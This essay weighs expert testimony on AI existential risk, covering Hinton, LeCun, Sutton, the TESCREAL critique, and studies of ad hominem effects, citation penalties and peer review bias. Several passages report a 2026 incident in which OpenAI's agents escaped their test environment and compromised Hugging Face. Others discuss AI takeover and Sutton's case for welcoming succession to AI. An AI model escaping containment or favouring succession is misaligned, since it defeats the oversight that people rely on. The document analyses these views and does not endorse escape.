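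Both surveys are now old for such a fast-moving field. In the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the study counted a financial loss of 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That doesn't measure belief in extinction either, since people can want a slower pace to protect jobs.

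The public statements of 2026 address loss of control more directly. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will outrun our ability to understand or control it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who considers a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* describes a similar estimate from a researcher at Anthropic.

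These people chose to speak, so their views can't show what the typical researcher believes. They may also have an interest in making their products sound powerful. But the claim that AI might escape human control isn't fringe, because too many relevant experts accept it. Few researchers, however, share the near-certainty of extinction that Yudkowsky has expressed.

### LeCun and the same discount

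Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that fears of an existential threat were "complete B.S." *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01 per cent, though its figures come from secondary sources. This is a minority view but probably not a fringe one, since some researchers in the 2023 survey answered zero.

Anyone who says that building neural networks gives Hinton no special foresight has to say the same of LeCun, but people often apply the rule only to the founder they disagree with. A reader who moves from the survey median of 5 per cent to 15, the middle of Hinton's range, is treating his word as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. Moving from 5 per cent to 0.01 on LeCun's word means giving it a ratio of about 530 in the other direction. To justify these shifts in the simple model of trust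 that Oaksford and Hahn use, the reader would have to be 54 per cent sure that Hinton is reliable and 99.6 per cent sure that LeCun is.

If the reader gives each founder a modest likelihood ratio of 1.5, Hinton's warning alone raises the probability from 5 to about 7 per cent, and LeCun's dismissal alone lowers it to about 3 per cent. Together they cancel out and leave it at 5 per cent, so the reader has to look at the arguments.

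LeCun makes two main arguments. He thinks language models are a dead end because they learn from text and don't understand the physical world. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which evolution gave to social animals like us, and that engineers can build safeguards into machines' objectives.

LeCun's first argument is about his own field, where his record is mixed. In January 2022 he said that even a vastly more powerful language model would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year. His prediction was as clearly wrong as Hinton's about radiologists, and it was closer to his own expertise than Hinton's was to his. LeCun may still be right that some other design will overtake language models. But he expects machines to surpass people eventually, so this argument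 would only mean that the danger comes later.

The second argument would remove the danger if it were sound, and LeCun is right that being intelligent doesn't make anything want power. But Hinton's third premise is a reply, because engineers train neural networks and can't simply choose what the networks will try to do. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to stay in and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its development as a result. The incident shows that one of the best-funded companies in the field could not contain its agents, though it doesn't show that the agents wanted to dominate. A probability below one in ten thousand requires great confidence that engineers will solve this problem, and LeCun's argument doesn't justify that confidence.

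LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made these statements, and Hinton had left Google before making his. A reader could reasonably trust LeCun's assurances a little less because of his job, but his job is not evidence about whether intelligence and ambition go together.

### Sutton and succession

Richard Sutton developed much of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it with Andrew Barto. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he said that people should prepare for the passing of power from humanity to AI and not fear it. He set out the reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

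1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to AI-enhanced people, is inevitable. He separately claims that we should be proud of it. He describes it as a great transition in the universe, from life that copies itself to minds designed by other minds, and says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring.

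Critics mostly call Sutton's view dangerous rather than ignorant. In a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues cited him when discussing people who might deliberately release an AI from human control because they welcome the outcome.

The four premises are factual, and the argument from them has gaps. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer even though there was no world government, so the lack of one doesn't prove that they can't restrain AI. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the American government to support an international effort to make such restraint possible. The fourth premise is close to Hinton's second and has the same weakness. Sutton's expertise helps most with the second and third, which many AI researchers would accept.

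Hinton and Sutton therefore agree on much of the science but differ in how they feel about the result. Death rates among haemophiliacs refuted Duesberg, but no experiment could show whether Hinton or Sutton is right. Sutton's pride in his successors is a value judgement that probably few people share, and calling it fringe would treat it as a failed factual claim. His work on reinforcement learning gives him no more authority on this question than anyone else has.

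Even if AI succession were inevitable, it wouldn't follow that we should welcome it. Everyone dies eventually, but doctors still treat the sick because when and how people die matters. The comparison with offspring also leaves out that parents choose to have children, whereas most of the people AI would displace have had no say.

Sutton should be most troubled by the objection that the successors might feel nothing. If brilliant machines with no experiences replaced humanity, nobody would be left to enjoy the universe, and few people would be proud of that. Hinton's claim that chatbots have experiences therefore matters a great deal to whether anyone should be glad if this happened, even though it has no bearing on whether AI could take over.

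## When critics reject AI risk because of who believes it

Readers can check the claims of Turing, Hinton and the others one at a time. A good deal of writing against AI risk instead discusses the people who believe those claims, who may be cultish, rich or heirs to an ugly intellectual tradition. Some of this is guilt by association. But the better critics usually combine it with objections that would hold no matter who believed the claims, so it helps to consider the two separately.

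### Strangers in robes

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb. People still pass it around, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold it with approval in June. Cegłowski finds six premises in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence:

- thinking minds exist
- they arise from ordinary physics
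- minds far more capable than ours are possible
- computers can still become much smaller and faster
- an artificial mind would work at electronic speed
- whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself

He then attacks the argument in two ways. From what he calls the inside view, he considers the premises on their merits and raises eleven objections. He illustrates the outside view, which sets the content aside, with people in funny robes who come to the door and make an unanswerable case that a UFO will arrive in two years. They live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski thinks a sensible person shuts the door anyway. He thinks AI risk deserves similar treatment because of what believing in it does to people, and says that in his industry "the self-professed rationalists are the craziest ones of all".

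The outside view is decent advice for someone who can't check the argument, but a field can check it. Cegłowski says he is very easily persuaded, so his finding an argument convincing is weak evidence that it is right. Suppose one in a thousand warnings of this kind is true, and a listener like him would believe 90 per cent of the true ones and 60 per cent of the false ones. Being convinced should then raise his credence from 0.1 per cent to only 0.15 per cent. A specialist who would also believe 90 per cent of the true ones, but only 1 per cent of the false ones, should go to about 8 per cent after being convinced by the same case.

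Cegłowski's opening example also weakens his argument. In 1945, he says, physicists preparing to test the atomic bomb asked whether it could set fire to the atmosphere. They were unusual people living in a guarded desert compound and worrying about the end of the world, so on form and context alone they look about as bad as the visitors in robes. Yet Cegłowski calls their concern legitimate and trusts their answer because they understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate it, which is an inside-view reason.

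Cegłowski also does some double counting. His outside view lists immortality, the colonisation of the galaxy and the belief that we live in a simulation, but people who believe these things look odd largely because they believe them. Gray (2017), in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from Yudkowsky's institute, reads the talk as asking people to be sceptical of the premises and "doubly skeptical" of the extreme claims that seem to follow. Some extra caution is fine when a conclusion has many premises. But a reader who has already marked the idea down for being strange shouldn't mark it down again because strange people accept it, unless they are strange in some other way.

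Cegłowski says that anyone persuaded by AI risk has to adopt the whole basket of beliefs. That would be a fair objection if it were true, since a claim that implies something absurd is probably false. But Hinton's three premises include nothing about immortality, simulations or outer space.

The group of people who believe in AI risk has also changed. In 2016 Cegłowski was mainly describing Silicon Valley enthusiasts. By 2023, the survey by Grace and colleagues found, many AI researchers took the danger seriously. Anyone who counted the character of the believers against the idea in 2016 ought to count the researchers' concern somewhat in its favour now.

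Some of Cegłowski's inside objections have held up better than others. He was right that progress was coming from training fairly simple neural networks on large amounts of data, not from programs that rewrite themselves. He was wrong to expect that people would have to look after an AI for decades before it could do much. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it with the technology of the day, which was reasonable in 2016 but is out of date after incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents. Another of the eleven objections is that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of programming ethics into a superintelligence. This is a good criticism of plans to build one safely, but it is also a strong reason to fear that somebody will try.

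### What the TESCREAL paper claims

The most influential criticism of this kind is "The TESCREAL Bundle", which Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist known for work on algorithmic bias. Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to one of the movements they now attack. The acronym stands for:

- *transhumanism*, the use of technology to enhance people radically
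- *extropianism*, the first organised transhumanist movement
- *singularitarianism*, the expectation that AI will improve itself explosively
- *cosmism*, which looks forward to colonising and re-engineering the universe
- *rationalism*, the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better
- *effective altruism*, the attempt to do the most good on the evidence
- *longtermism*, the view that the far future matters enormously in ethics

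In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public discussion, Torres says that the same people repeatedly appeared in several of these movements. Bostrom alone had ties to most of them, and listing everyone's connections had made the paper unmanageable.

The paper mixes claims about history, motives and truth. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others, so it helps to separate them.

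| Claim | Subject | What would support it | Effect on the case for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other movements descend from it** | History | Old books and letters | None |
| **These ideologies drive the race to build general AI** | Motives | Founders' writings, records of funding | Slightly strengthens it, since somebody has to be building the thing |
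| **Racist and ableist attitudes are widespread in these communities** | Motives | A fair sample of what members think | None, but it affects whom to trust on some questions |
| **Companies talk about safety to avoid blame for present harms** | Motives | The companies' conduct | None, but it weakens the companies' own testimony |
| **Nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose** | Truth | Engineering | Strengthens it |

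The history is probably the best supported of these. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and tried to control who had children. The second came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

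But Galton also discovered regression to the mean while studying heredity, and nobody rejects it for that reason. Knowing where an idea came from can help readers decide where to look for a bad assumption, but they still have to find one before they can reject the idea.

The most likely candidate is intelligence. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which applies the TESCREAL argument to AI safety, traces the TESCREAL bundle's idea of intelligence to the early eugenicists and their use of IQ. The case for AI risk doesn't need intelligence to be a single quantity that some groups inherit more of. If it did, this would be a serious objection. The rest of Hinton's argument is unchanged if one drops the word and says that companies are building systems that may come to outdo people at programming, planning, persuasion and hacking. Cegłowski had already objected, without mentioning eugenics, that intelligence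 may not be a single thing like processor speed.

The evidence about attitudes is harder to weigh. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute Gebru founded, describes racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism as widespread in the movement to build general AI. The paper quotes objectionable statements by leading figures and points to their support for Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and IQ. Such quotations show that some prominent people held or tolerated these views, but they can't show how common the views are, just as a list of eccentric laureates can't show how common Nobel disease is.

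Other critics look at what the warnings accomplish. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports the suggestion that elites focus on extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to affect them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) says that talk of extinction diverts attention and resources from current problems and helps concentrate control over AI in a few hands. Both could be right about why the subject attracts money, but that has no bearing on whether the danger is real, because people can benefit from giving a true warning.

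The remaining claim, about testing, is the paper's best argument and gets the least attention. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres say that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific application, but not an undefined system like general AI. An engineer can test a bridge because it has a known job and a maximum load, but a machine that is supposed to do everything has no such specification. This argument has nothing to do with Galton, and people who worry about AI takeover say very similar things. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build well-defined systems instead, which would rule out most of what Yudkowsky fears.

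The most useful claim in *Whose Safety?* is that AI companies' rules for when they must act on a risk leave out harms to Black people. Anyone can check this by reading the rules. If the claim is right, people can fix the rules without agreeing about the origins of transhumanism.

### Brennan's reply

The fullest reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. It grants that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths, but both assume that AI will transform the future and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant looking at American politics would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common.

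Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also denies that the worry rests on multiplying a tiny probability by trillions of future people. Cegłowski calls that calculation the hallmark of AI alarmism, and Gebru recalls someone presenting it to her more than a decade ago. Brennan replies that most people who reorganise their lives around AI think it is coming soon and may well kill everyone.

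A rough calculation supports Brennan here. The median researcher in the surveys gives a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If that outcome is the death of everyone now alive, the expected toll is 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million people, and lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million in expectation. This calculation counts no future people. A critic can still doubt the 5 per cent, but that is a disagreement about how likely the outcome is.

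Longtermism does matter to a different claim, that a very small reduction in extinction risk is worth more than saving many people alive today. That claim depends on counting the trillions of people who might live in the future, so a critic who rejects longtermism can reasonably reject it too.

The rest of the reply is weaker. Brennan first says that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, such as how dangerous AI is compared with climate change, but by the end says it is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". These can't both be right, and the first is much more plausible. Brennan also says that Torres can dismiss the whole bundle because Torres opposes economic growth. This explains a critic's view by the critic's ideology, as Torres does to others. Brennan says little about eugenics or testing, so Gebru's half of the paper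 goes mostly unanswered.

### Bostrom, the Zizians and Thiel

Critics often bring up three associations. The question for each is which premise of the argument would fail if the worst reading of the association were true.

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, emailed a mailing list for extropians. He wrote that he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur when describing how others would hear such a remark. He published the email himself in January 2023 with an apology, in which he called it disgusting and said it did not represent his views, then or now. Many readers found the apology evasive because he left the question of genetic differences between groups to others instead of rejecting the idea. Oxford University, his employer, held an inquiry. According to Bostrom's website, the university concluded in August 2023 that it did not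 consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

None of the six premises that Cegłowski found in Bostrom's book is about human groups, so none depends on the email. The email is some evidence for Gebru and Torres's claim about attitudes on that mailing list in the 1990s. It could also reasonably make readers more careful with Bostrom's work on choosing embryos for intelligence, where his judgement about heredity and human worth matters a lot. That work appears in the same book, but the argument about AI does not depend on it.

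The Zizians are a small group that formed at the edge of the rationalist community and that outsiders named after the blogger Ziz LaSota. California prosecutors charged two people with attempted murder over a 2022 attack on a landlord, Curtis Lind, and charged a third with murdering him in January 2025. In August 2025 a federal grand jury in Vermont indicted another person, whom the authorities link to the group, for the murder of Border Patrol agent David Maland. LaSota faced trespassing and weapons charges in Maryland that year. None of these accusations has been proven in court.

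Even if juries convict every defendant, the convictions won't be evidence about whether engineers can control advanced AI, though they might be evidence about the community. Believing that everyone is about to die could make some unstable people more dangerous, which is a reason to talk about the risk carefully and to watch for people in trouble. But violent people have attached themselves to many causes, including animal welfare and opposition to abortion, and few would judge the merits of those causes by the crimes.

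Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor, was one of the largest early donors to Yudkowsky's institute. In the Truthdig discussion, Gebru recalls hearing that Thiel had told an effective altruism conference more than ten years earlier that AI was the most important thing to work on. He has since changed sides. In autumn 2025 he gave a series of private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. The Washington Post reported from recordings that he described a modern Antichrist as "a luddite who wants to stop all science" and named Yudkowsky as an example.

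Thiel supported concern about AI risk in 2013 and opposes it now, though the argument hardly changed in between. If his support was a reason to doubt the argument then, his opposition must be a reason to believe it now. It is simpler to conclude that his opinion was never much evidence. His money deserves more suspicion, because it affected who could afford to study the problem. But Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres's list of wealthy backers includes both Andreessen and the safety donor Jaan Tallinn, so the list can't be used to judge which of them is right.

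### How well attacks on scientists work

Attacks on a person can change minds even when they shouldn't. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, first with 439 students and then with 199 American adults. Participants read 24 short scientific claims, half of which were included to disguise the study's purpose. The claims were invented or obscure so that participants wouldn't already have an opinion. In one, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers.

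Six of the claims came with an extra sentence criticising the study, the scientist or both. Participants rated their attitude to each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and the researchers compared each criticised claim's rating with the average rating for the same claim on its own. A negative difference means the criticism made the claim less convincing.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
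|---|---|---|
| **The study had a flaw, such as no control group** | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| **The scientist made up data for this study** | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| **The scientist made up data for an earlier study** | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| **The scientist had a financial interest in the result** | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| **The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards** | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| **Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy** | −0.15 | −0.12 |

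The first four criticisms worked about equally well, with no statistically significant differences between them. The last two had no significant effect. So telling people that a company had paid the scientist did about as much damage as telling them the study was badly designed. Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the data to do more damage.

As with the dialogues Oaksford and Hahn used, this isn't necessarily irrational, because the participants had only a scientist's word to go on. The only example baseline the researchers give is 3.03. A shift of 0.7 would take that to 3.73, a little past the midpoint of 3.5, so readers would have ended up roughly undecided, not convinced of the opposite.

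It is more surprising that sloppiness made no difference, since sloppy researchers surely get more things wrong. One possible reason is the evidence behind each charge. In the Martinez example, an ethics committee had found the fraud, but the sloppiness was only colleagues' impression, so readers may have dismissed it as gossip rather than decided that incompetence doesn't matter.

The experiments show that charges of fraud and financial interest are effective. None of the six criticisms was about a scientist's strange beliefs or unpleasant friends, so the experiments don't show whether attacks like Cegłowski's or Torres's are effective too.

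In a later study, *Source Related Argumentation Found in Science Websites*, Barnes, Neumann and Draznin-Nagy (2020) collected 69 web pages that argued for or against the scientific mainstream on AIDS, climate change, genetically modified crops and vaccines. They found 609 attacks on sources. The most common kind accused someone of a bad action, usually lying, hiding information or something similar. Thirty-four were plain abuse, and only two attacked a source for its associations.

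Pages that opposed the mainstream contained about 108 attacks on sources per 10,000 words, compared with about 41 on pages that supported it. But on genetically modified crops the two rates were almost the same, so readers can't reliably identify the wrong side by counting attacks. The pages were also not a random sample, and one person chose the passages to classify.

Guilt by association may be rare in those four disputes, or writers may have found that it doesn't work. It seems much more common in writing about AI risk, though nobody appears to have counted.

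### When origins do count

Who holds a belief can matter. The simplest way to find out whether it does is to remove every premise that only the suspect group accepts and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, it is fair to question the group's reliability. The argument for AI risk doesn't depend on transhumanism. Without longtermism, it no longer supports ranking tiny cuts in extinction risk above present lives, but the 400 million expected deaths remain.

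Selection is a more serious worry for people who believe in AI risk. Imagine that 1,000 people read the argument, 50 find it compelling, and 40 of those make a career of it. A poll of specialists would then find almost complete agreement about an argument that 95 per cent of readers had rejected. Something like this must happen in AI safety, because few people spend their careers on a danger they think is imaginary. The remedy is to survey people chosen for some reason other than their views on AI risk. The AI Impacts surveys did this, although the people they contacted could choose not to respond.

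The critics' side also has a selection problem, because someone who finds the idea silly will usually work on something else instead of writing a careful refutation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the case against is common in the media, but that hardly any scholarly work develops it rigorously. This may only be because the people who could write a good refutation are busy with other work, though believers sometimes treat it as a sign that none exists.

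A financial interest matters in proportion to how much it changes what somebody would say. Suppose an independent expert would call AI safe 80 per cent of the time if it is safe and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. A listener who initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI is safe should raise that to 80 per cent after hearing the expert call it safe. If an employee with a financial interest would call AI safe 95 per cent of the time if it is safe and 80 per cent of the time if it isn't, the listener should go up to only 54 per cent. The employee's interest makes the reassurance very weak evidence of safety, but doesn't make it evidence of danger.

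Before discounting a claim because of self-interest, one also has to know whether that interest favors making the claim. When an AI company warns that its products could escape human control, critics say the warning advertises how powerful the products are, while believers say it invites regulation the company would rather avoid. Both effects are real, and unless someone can show which is larger, the company's motives give little reason to trust or discount the warning.

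The last check is to remove everyone connected with the suspect source and see what support remains. This is hard for AI risk, since even the researchers surveyed in 2016 might have picked up the idea from Bostrom's book. But the worry is older than Thiel's funding and the modern forms of these movements. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Agents also got out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026, and an engineer who has never heard of transhumanism can study how that happened.

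### Dismissing the critics

People who worry about AI risk often say that their critics are defending the industry that pays them. The same checks apply to this charge. LeCun's job at Meta was a reason to discount his assurances, but not his arguments. Anyone who ignores him because of his salary would also have to ignore the 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, because they worked for AI companies.

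The charge doesn't even fit some of the critics. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models, and founded an institute to counter the influence of big technology companies. People who dismiss her and Torres usually bring up their personal history instead. Brennan's essay says near the start that the subject is personal for Torres, a former longtermist. That may be true, but former members often know a movement well, and a grudge has no bearing on how hard it is to test a general-purpose system.

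Financial interests should matter when a claim can't be checked by outsiders. If a company says its unreleased model passed every safety test but won't publish the tests, readers are relying on the word of someone with a great deal to gain. The same is true when a safety organisation describes an alarming result, keeps the details private and asks its donors for more money.

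## Decisions on citation, review, platforms and honours

Even when a field agrees on which of a founder's claims are true, people still have to decide how to treat the founder. These decisions have consequences that a judgement of truth does not. Citing a theorem credits its author, which can help their career. Inviting someone to speak gives them the host's audience, and honouring someone endorses them as a person, at least in part.

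### Citing people who behaved badly

The philosopher and legal scholar Brian Leiter (2018), in *Academic Ethics*, told scholars to "cite work that is relevant regardless of the author's misdeeds". His examples include Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic and was an anti-Semite, and Martin Heidegger, who was a Nazi. A logician who left out Frege would mislead readers about where the subject came from. In Leiter Reports' *Blast from the past* (2022), he called it a kind of malpractice to drop an important author from a course for such reasons. Why Evolution Is True's *Should we cite the scientific work of colleagues who were sexual harassers?* (2023) quotes a similar rule from the American Astronomical Society's code of ethics, under which "deliberate, wanton omission of a pertinent author" is unacceptable.

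Leiter was answering Nikki Usher, a professor of media at George Washington University (The College Fix, *Scholars should cite past works regardless of awful behavior of authors*). Usher complained that universities may punish harassers but that the harassers' "citational legacy will live on", partly through routine citations that reviewers expect to see (quoted in Simple Justice, *When Good Ideas Come From "Awful" People*, 2018). A historian writing for the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2018) found Leiter's argument "jarring and untrue", and asked how many women of colour and working-class scholars people skip in order to cite the familiar and elite. A reply on a University of Alabama blog said Leiter could cite someone like Heidegger if he also mentioned the moral lapses.

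Leiter and Usher are partly talking about different kinds of citation. Usher is right that nobody would miss the routine ones, but that is true no matter who wrote the cited paper. A citation that records who discovered something cannot be replaced. Duesberg and Vogt found the first cancer gene, and a history of the subject that leaves them out is wrong. The historian's question is a good reason to read more widely, though scholars can also be overlooked in favour of decent people.

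A note about a cited author is worth adding when it helps readers judge the claim. Anyone who cites Cameron and Pauling's 1976 paper on vitamin C should cite the Mayo Clinic's trials as well. A note on Pauling's later opinions in a paper about chemical bonds would only show that the writer disapproves of them.

### What happens to earlier work after a scandal

In practice, scientists don't follow Leiter's rule very closely. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, studied university scientists who had a paper retracted. Citations to their earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10 per cent relative to those of other authors, as if readers had decided the work was mediocre all along. Eminent scientists lost more citations than others when the retraction was for fraud or misconduct, but not when it was for an honest mistake.

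Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, traced about 45,000 earlier papers by 1,737 authors who each had a single retraction. When the authors had not reported the error themselves, citations to their earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year, and by 12.5 per cent after five years or more. The average author had 26 earlier papers, which together lost 2.4 citations a year, nearly as many as the 2.9 that the average retracted paper lost.

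Authors who reported their own errors had no measurable loss on their earlier work. This may not show that scientists reward honesty, because the errors that people report themselves may also be more innocent. Still, a founder who admits mistakes deserves more trust than one who never does.

The penalty for sexual misconduct is about as large as the penalty for a retraction, although a retraction is at least some evidence about the author's other papers and sexual misconduct is hardly any. Widmann, Rose and Chugunova (2023), in *Allegations of Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research*, compared papers by 212 accused scientists with others from the same journal issues. After the allegations became public, citations to the accused scientists' earlier papers fell by 5.25 per cent a year. Former co-authors cited them 28.7 per cent less, co-authors of those co-authors about 8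 per cent less, and more distant researchers no less than before. The published version, which Rion (2025) summarises in *Does the Scientific Community Sanction Sexual Misconduct?*, covers 210 scientists and has similar results.

Widmann and colleagues think that news of the allegations spreads through networks of colleagues. They also think that men who had worked with the accused were trying to distance themselves, because in papers by former co-authors, citations of the accused fell about twice as much when the first author was male as when the first author was female. Neither explanation has much to do with whether the cited papers are right.

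Scientists may not realise that they cite colleagues less after allegations of sexual misconduct. Maimone, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations*, asked 240 academics to choose between two equally relevant papers, one by someone accused of sexual harassment and one by someone accused of making up data. Eighty-five per cent said they would rather cite the alleged harasser. In the citation data, however, papers by scholars accused of sexual misconduct lost about two citations a year relative to the controls, while papers by those accused of scientific misconduct showed no detectable loss.

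Each group had only 15 scholars, so the second result is weak evidence against the clear fall that Lu and colleagues found in a far larger sample. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, Lu also pointed out that the scholars accused of sexual misconduct had been cited more than their controls beforehand, and that their fame may have strengthened the reaction. Still, a research group that believes it cites purely on merit should probably check its reference lists.

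None of these studies is about scientists whose offence was a fringe belief. The method of Widmann and colleagues could show whether Duesberg's or Montagnier's papers lost citations after each man adopted fringe views, but nobody seems to have used it for this.

### One paper under two names

Famous names also affect peer review. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested this with a real finance paper by two members of their team. One was Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and the other was Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 did. The main comparison is among 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author and who then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

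| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Smith** | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| **None** | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| **Inoua** | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Suppose a journal sends a paper to two reviewers and rejects it if either recommends rejection. If the reviewers judge independently, this paper would pass 60 per cent of the time under Smith's name and 12 per cent under Inoua's.

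Smith's name made reviewers more likely to agree that the paper's information was new, which a specialist should be able to judge without knowing who wrote it. His record could still be evidence about things they couldn't check. This was one paper at one journal, so the size of the gap may differ for other papers. When the invitation itself named Inoua, the people who agreed to review the paper were milder, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

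A founder's name could bias reviewers for or against a paper. While the name still impresses people, weak papers are accepted, and once the founder is notorious for fringe views, a sound paper may be rejected. Hiding the name from reviewers helps with both problems. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* (2017) compares 71 leading computer science conferences and reports that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers when reviewers could see authors' names. However, the conferences had chosen their own rules, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

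Anonymous review works less well when authors can choose whether to remove their names. IOP Publishing, a large physics publisher, encouraged authors to do so but did not require it. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* covers 156,015 submissions to 57 of IOP's journals and reports that first authors with more citations were less likely to remove their names. These are the authors whose names help them most. If reviewers notice this pattern, they will start to assume that an anonymous paper is by somebody unknown. Reviewers can also search for a paper's title online, which is why Huber and colleagues did not post or present their paper until they had collected the data.

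### Ignarro and the member's route

Louis Ignarro's membership of the US National Academy of Sciences let him skip ordinary peer review when he published his 2004 mouse study of ingredients in Herbalife's supplement. Los Angeles Business Journal's *Scientist Says He Should Have Disclosed Herbalife Interest* reports that his consulting firm received $1 million in royalties between June 2003 and September 2004. The academy's journal published its correction only after Bloomberg had reported the payments. According to Los Angeles Times' *Herbalife cozies up with UCLA* (2013), the journal also had to correct a second paper, and payments to a firm connected with Ignarro eventually reached $17.8 million.

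Ignarro replied that a colleague in Naples had led the study, that Herbalife had not funded it, and that the team had collected the data before his deal with the company. If so, the money can't have affected the measurements, but it could have affected how he described them, because he said his job was to review and edit the paper. He asked the journal to withdraw the correction, and the editor refused. His university accepted the explanation but thought he should have disclosed the payments.

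Anonymous review would not have caught this, because reviewers who don't know who the author is can't check who pays him. A journal therefore needs an editor who knows the author's name to check for financial interests, and reviewers who don't know it to judge the paper. Neither check works if eminent members can skip it.

### Invitations

A famous author attracts attention before anyone reads the work. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, 38.5 per cent of the researchers who answered agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua.

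An organiser considering a founder with fringe views can invite them to talk about their early work, have them debate a specialist, arrange a written exchange or decline to host them. A talk on the early work is usually harmless if the founder keeps to the subject. A debate is riskier, because a live audience can't look up references and may prefer the smoother speaker. A written exchange takes longer but lets each side check the other's claims. Declining makes most sense when listeners might act on a false claim before anyone can correct it, as patients with HIV might have done after hearing Duesberg.

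Declining can also do harm. It can make a founder look persecuted, and sometimes the founder has a valid point. Cancer doctors had good reason to hear Pauling's objection to the first Mayo trial in 1979, but much less reason after the third trial, in 1985.

### Watson's titles

James Watson shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA and directed Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory for more than 25 years. In 2007 he told a magazine that he was gloomy about Africa's prospects because tests showed Africans were less intelligent. Live Science's *James Watson, Co-Discoverer of DNA Structure, Stripped of Honors Over Racist Statements* recounts that the laboratory removed him as chancellor. He apologised and said the belief had no scientific basis.

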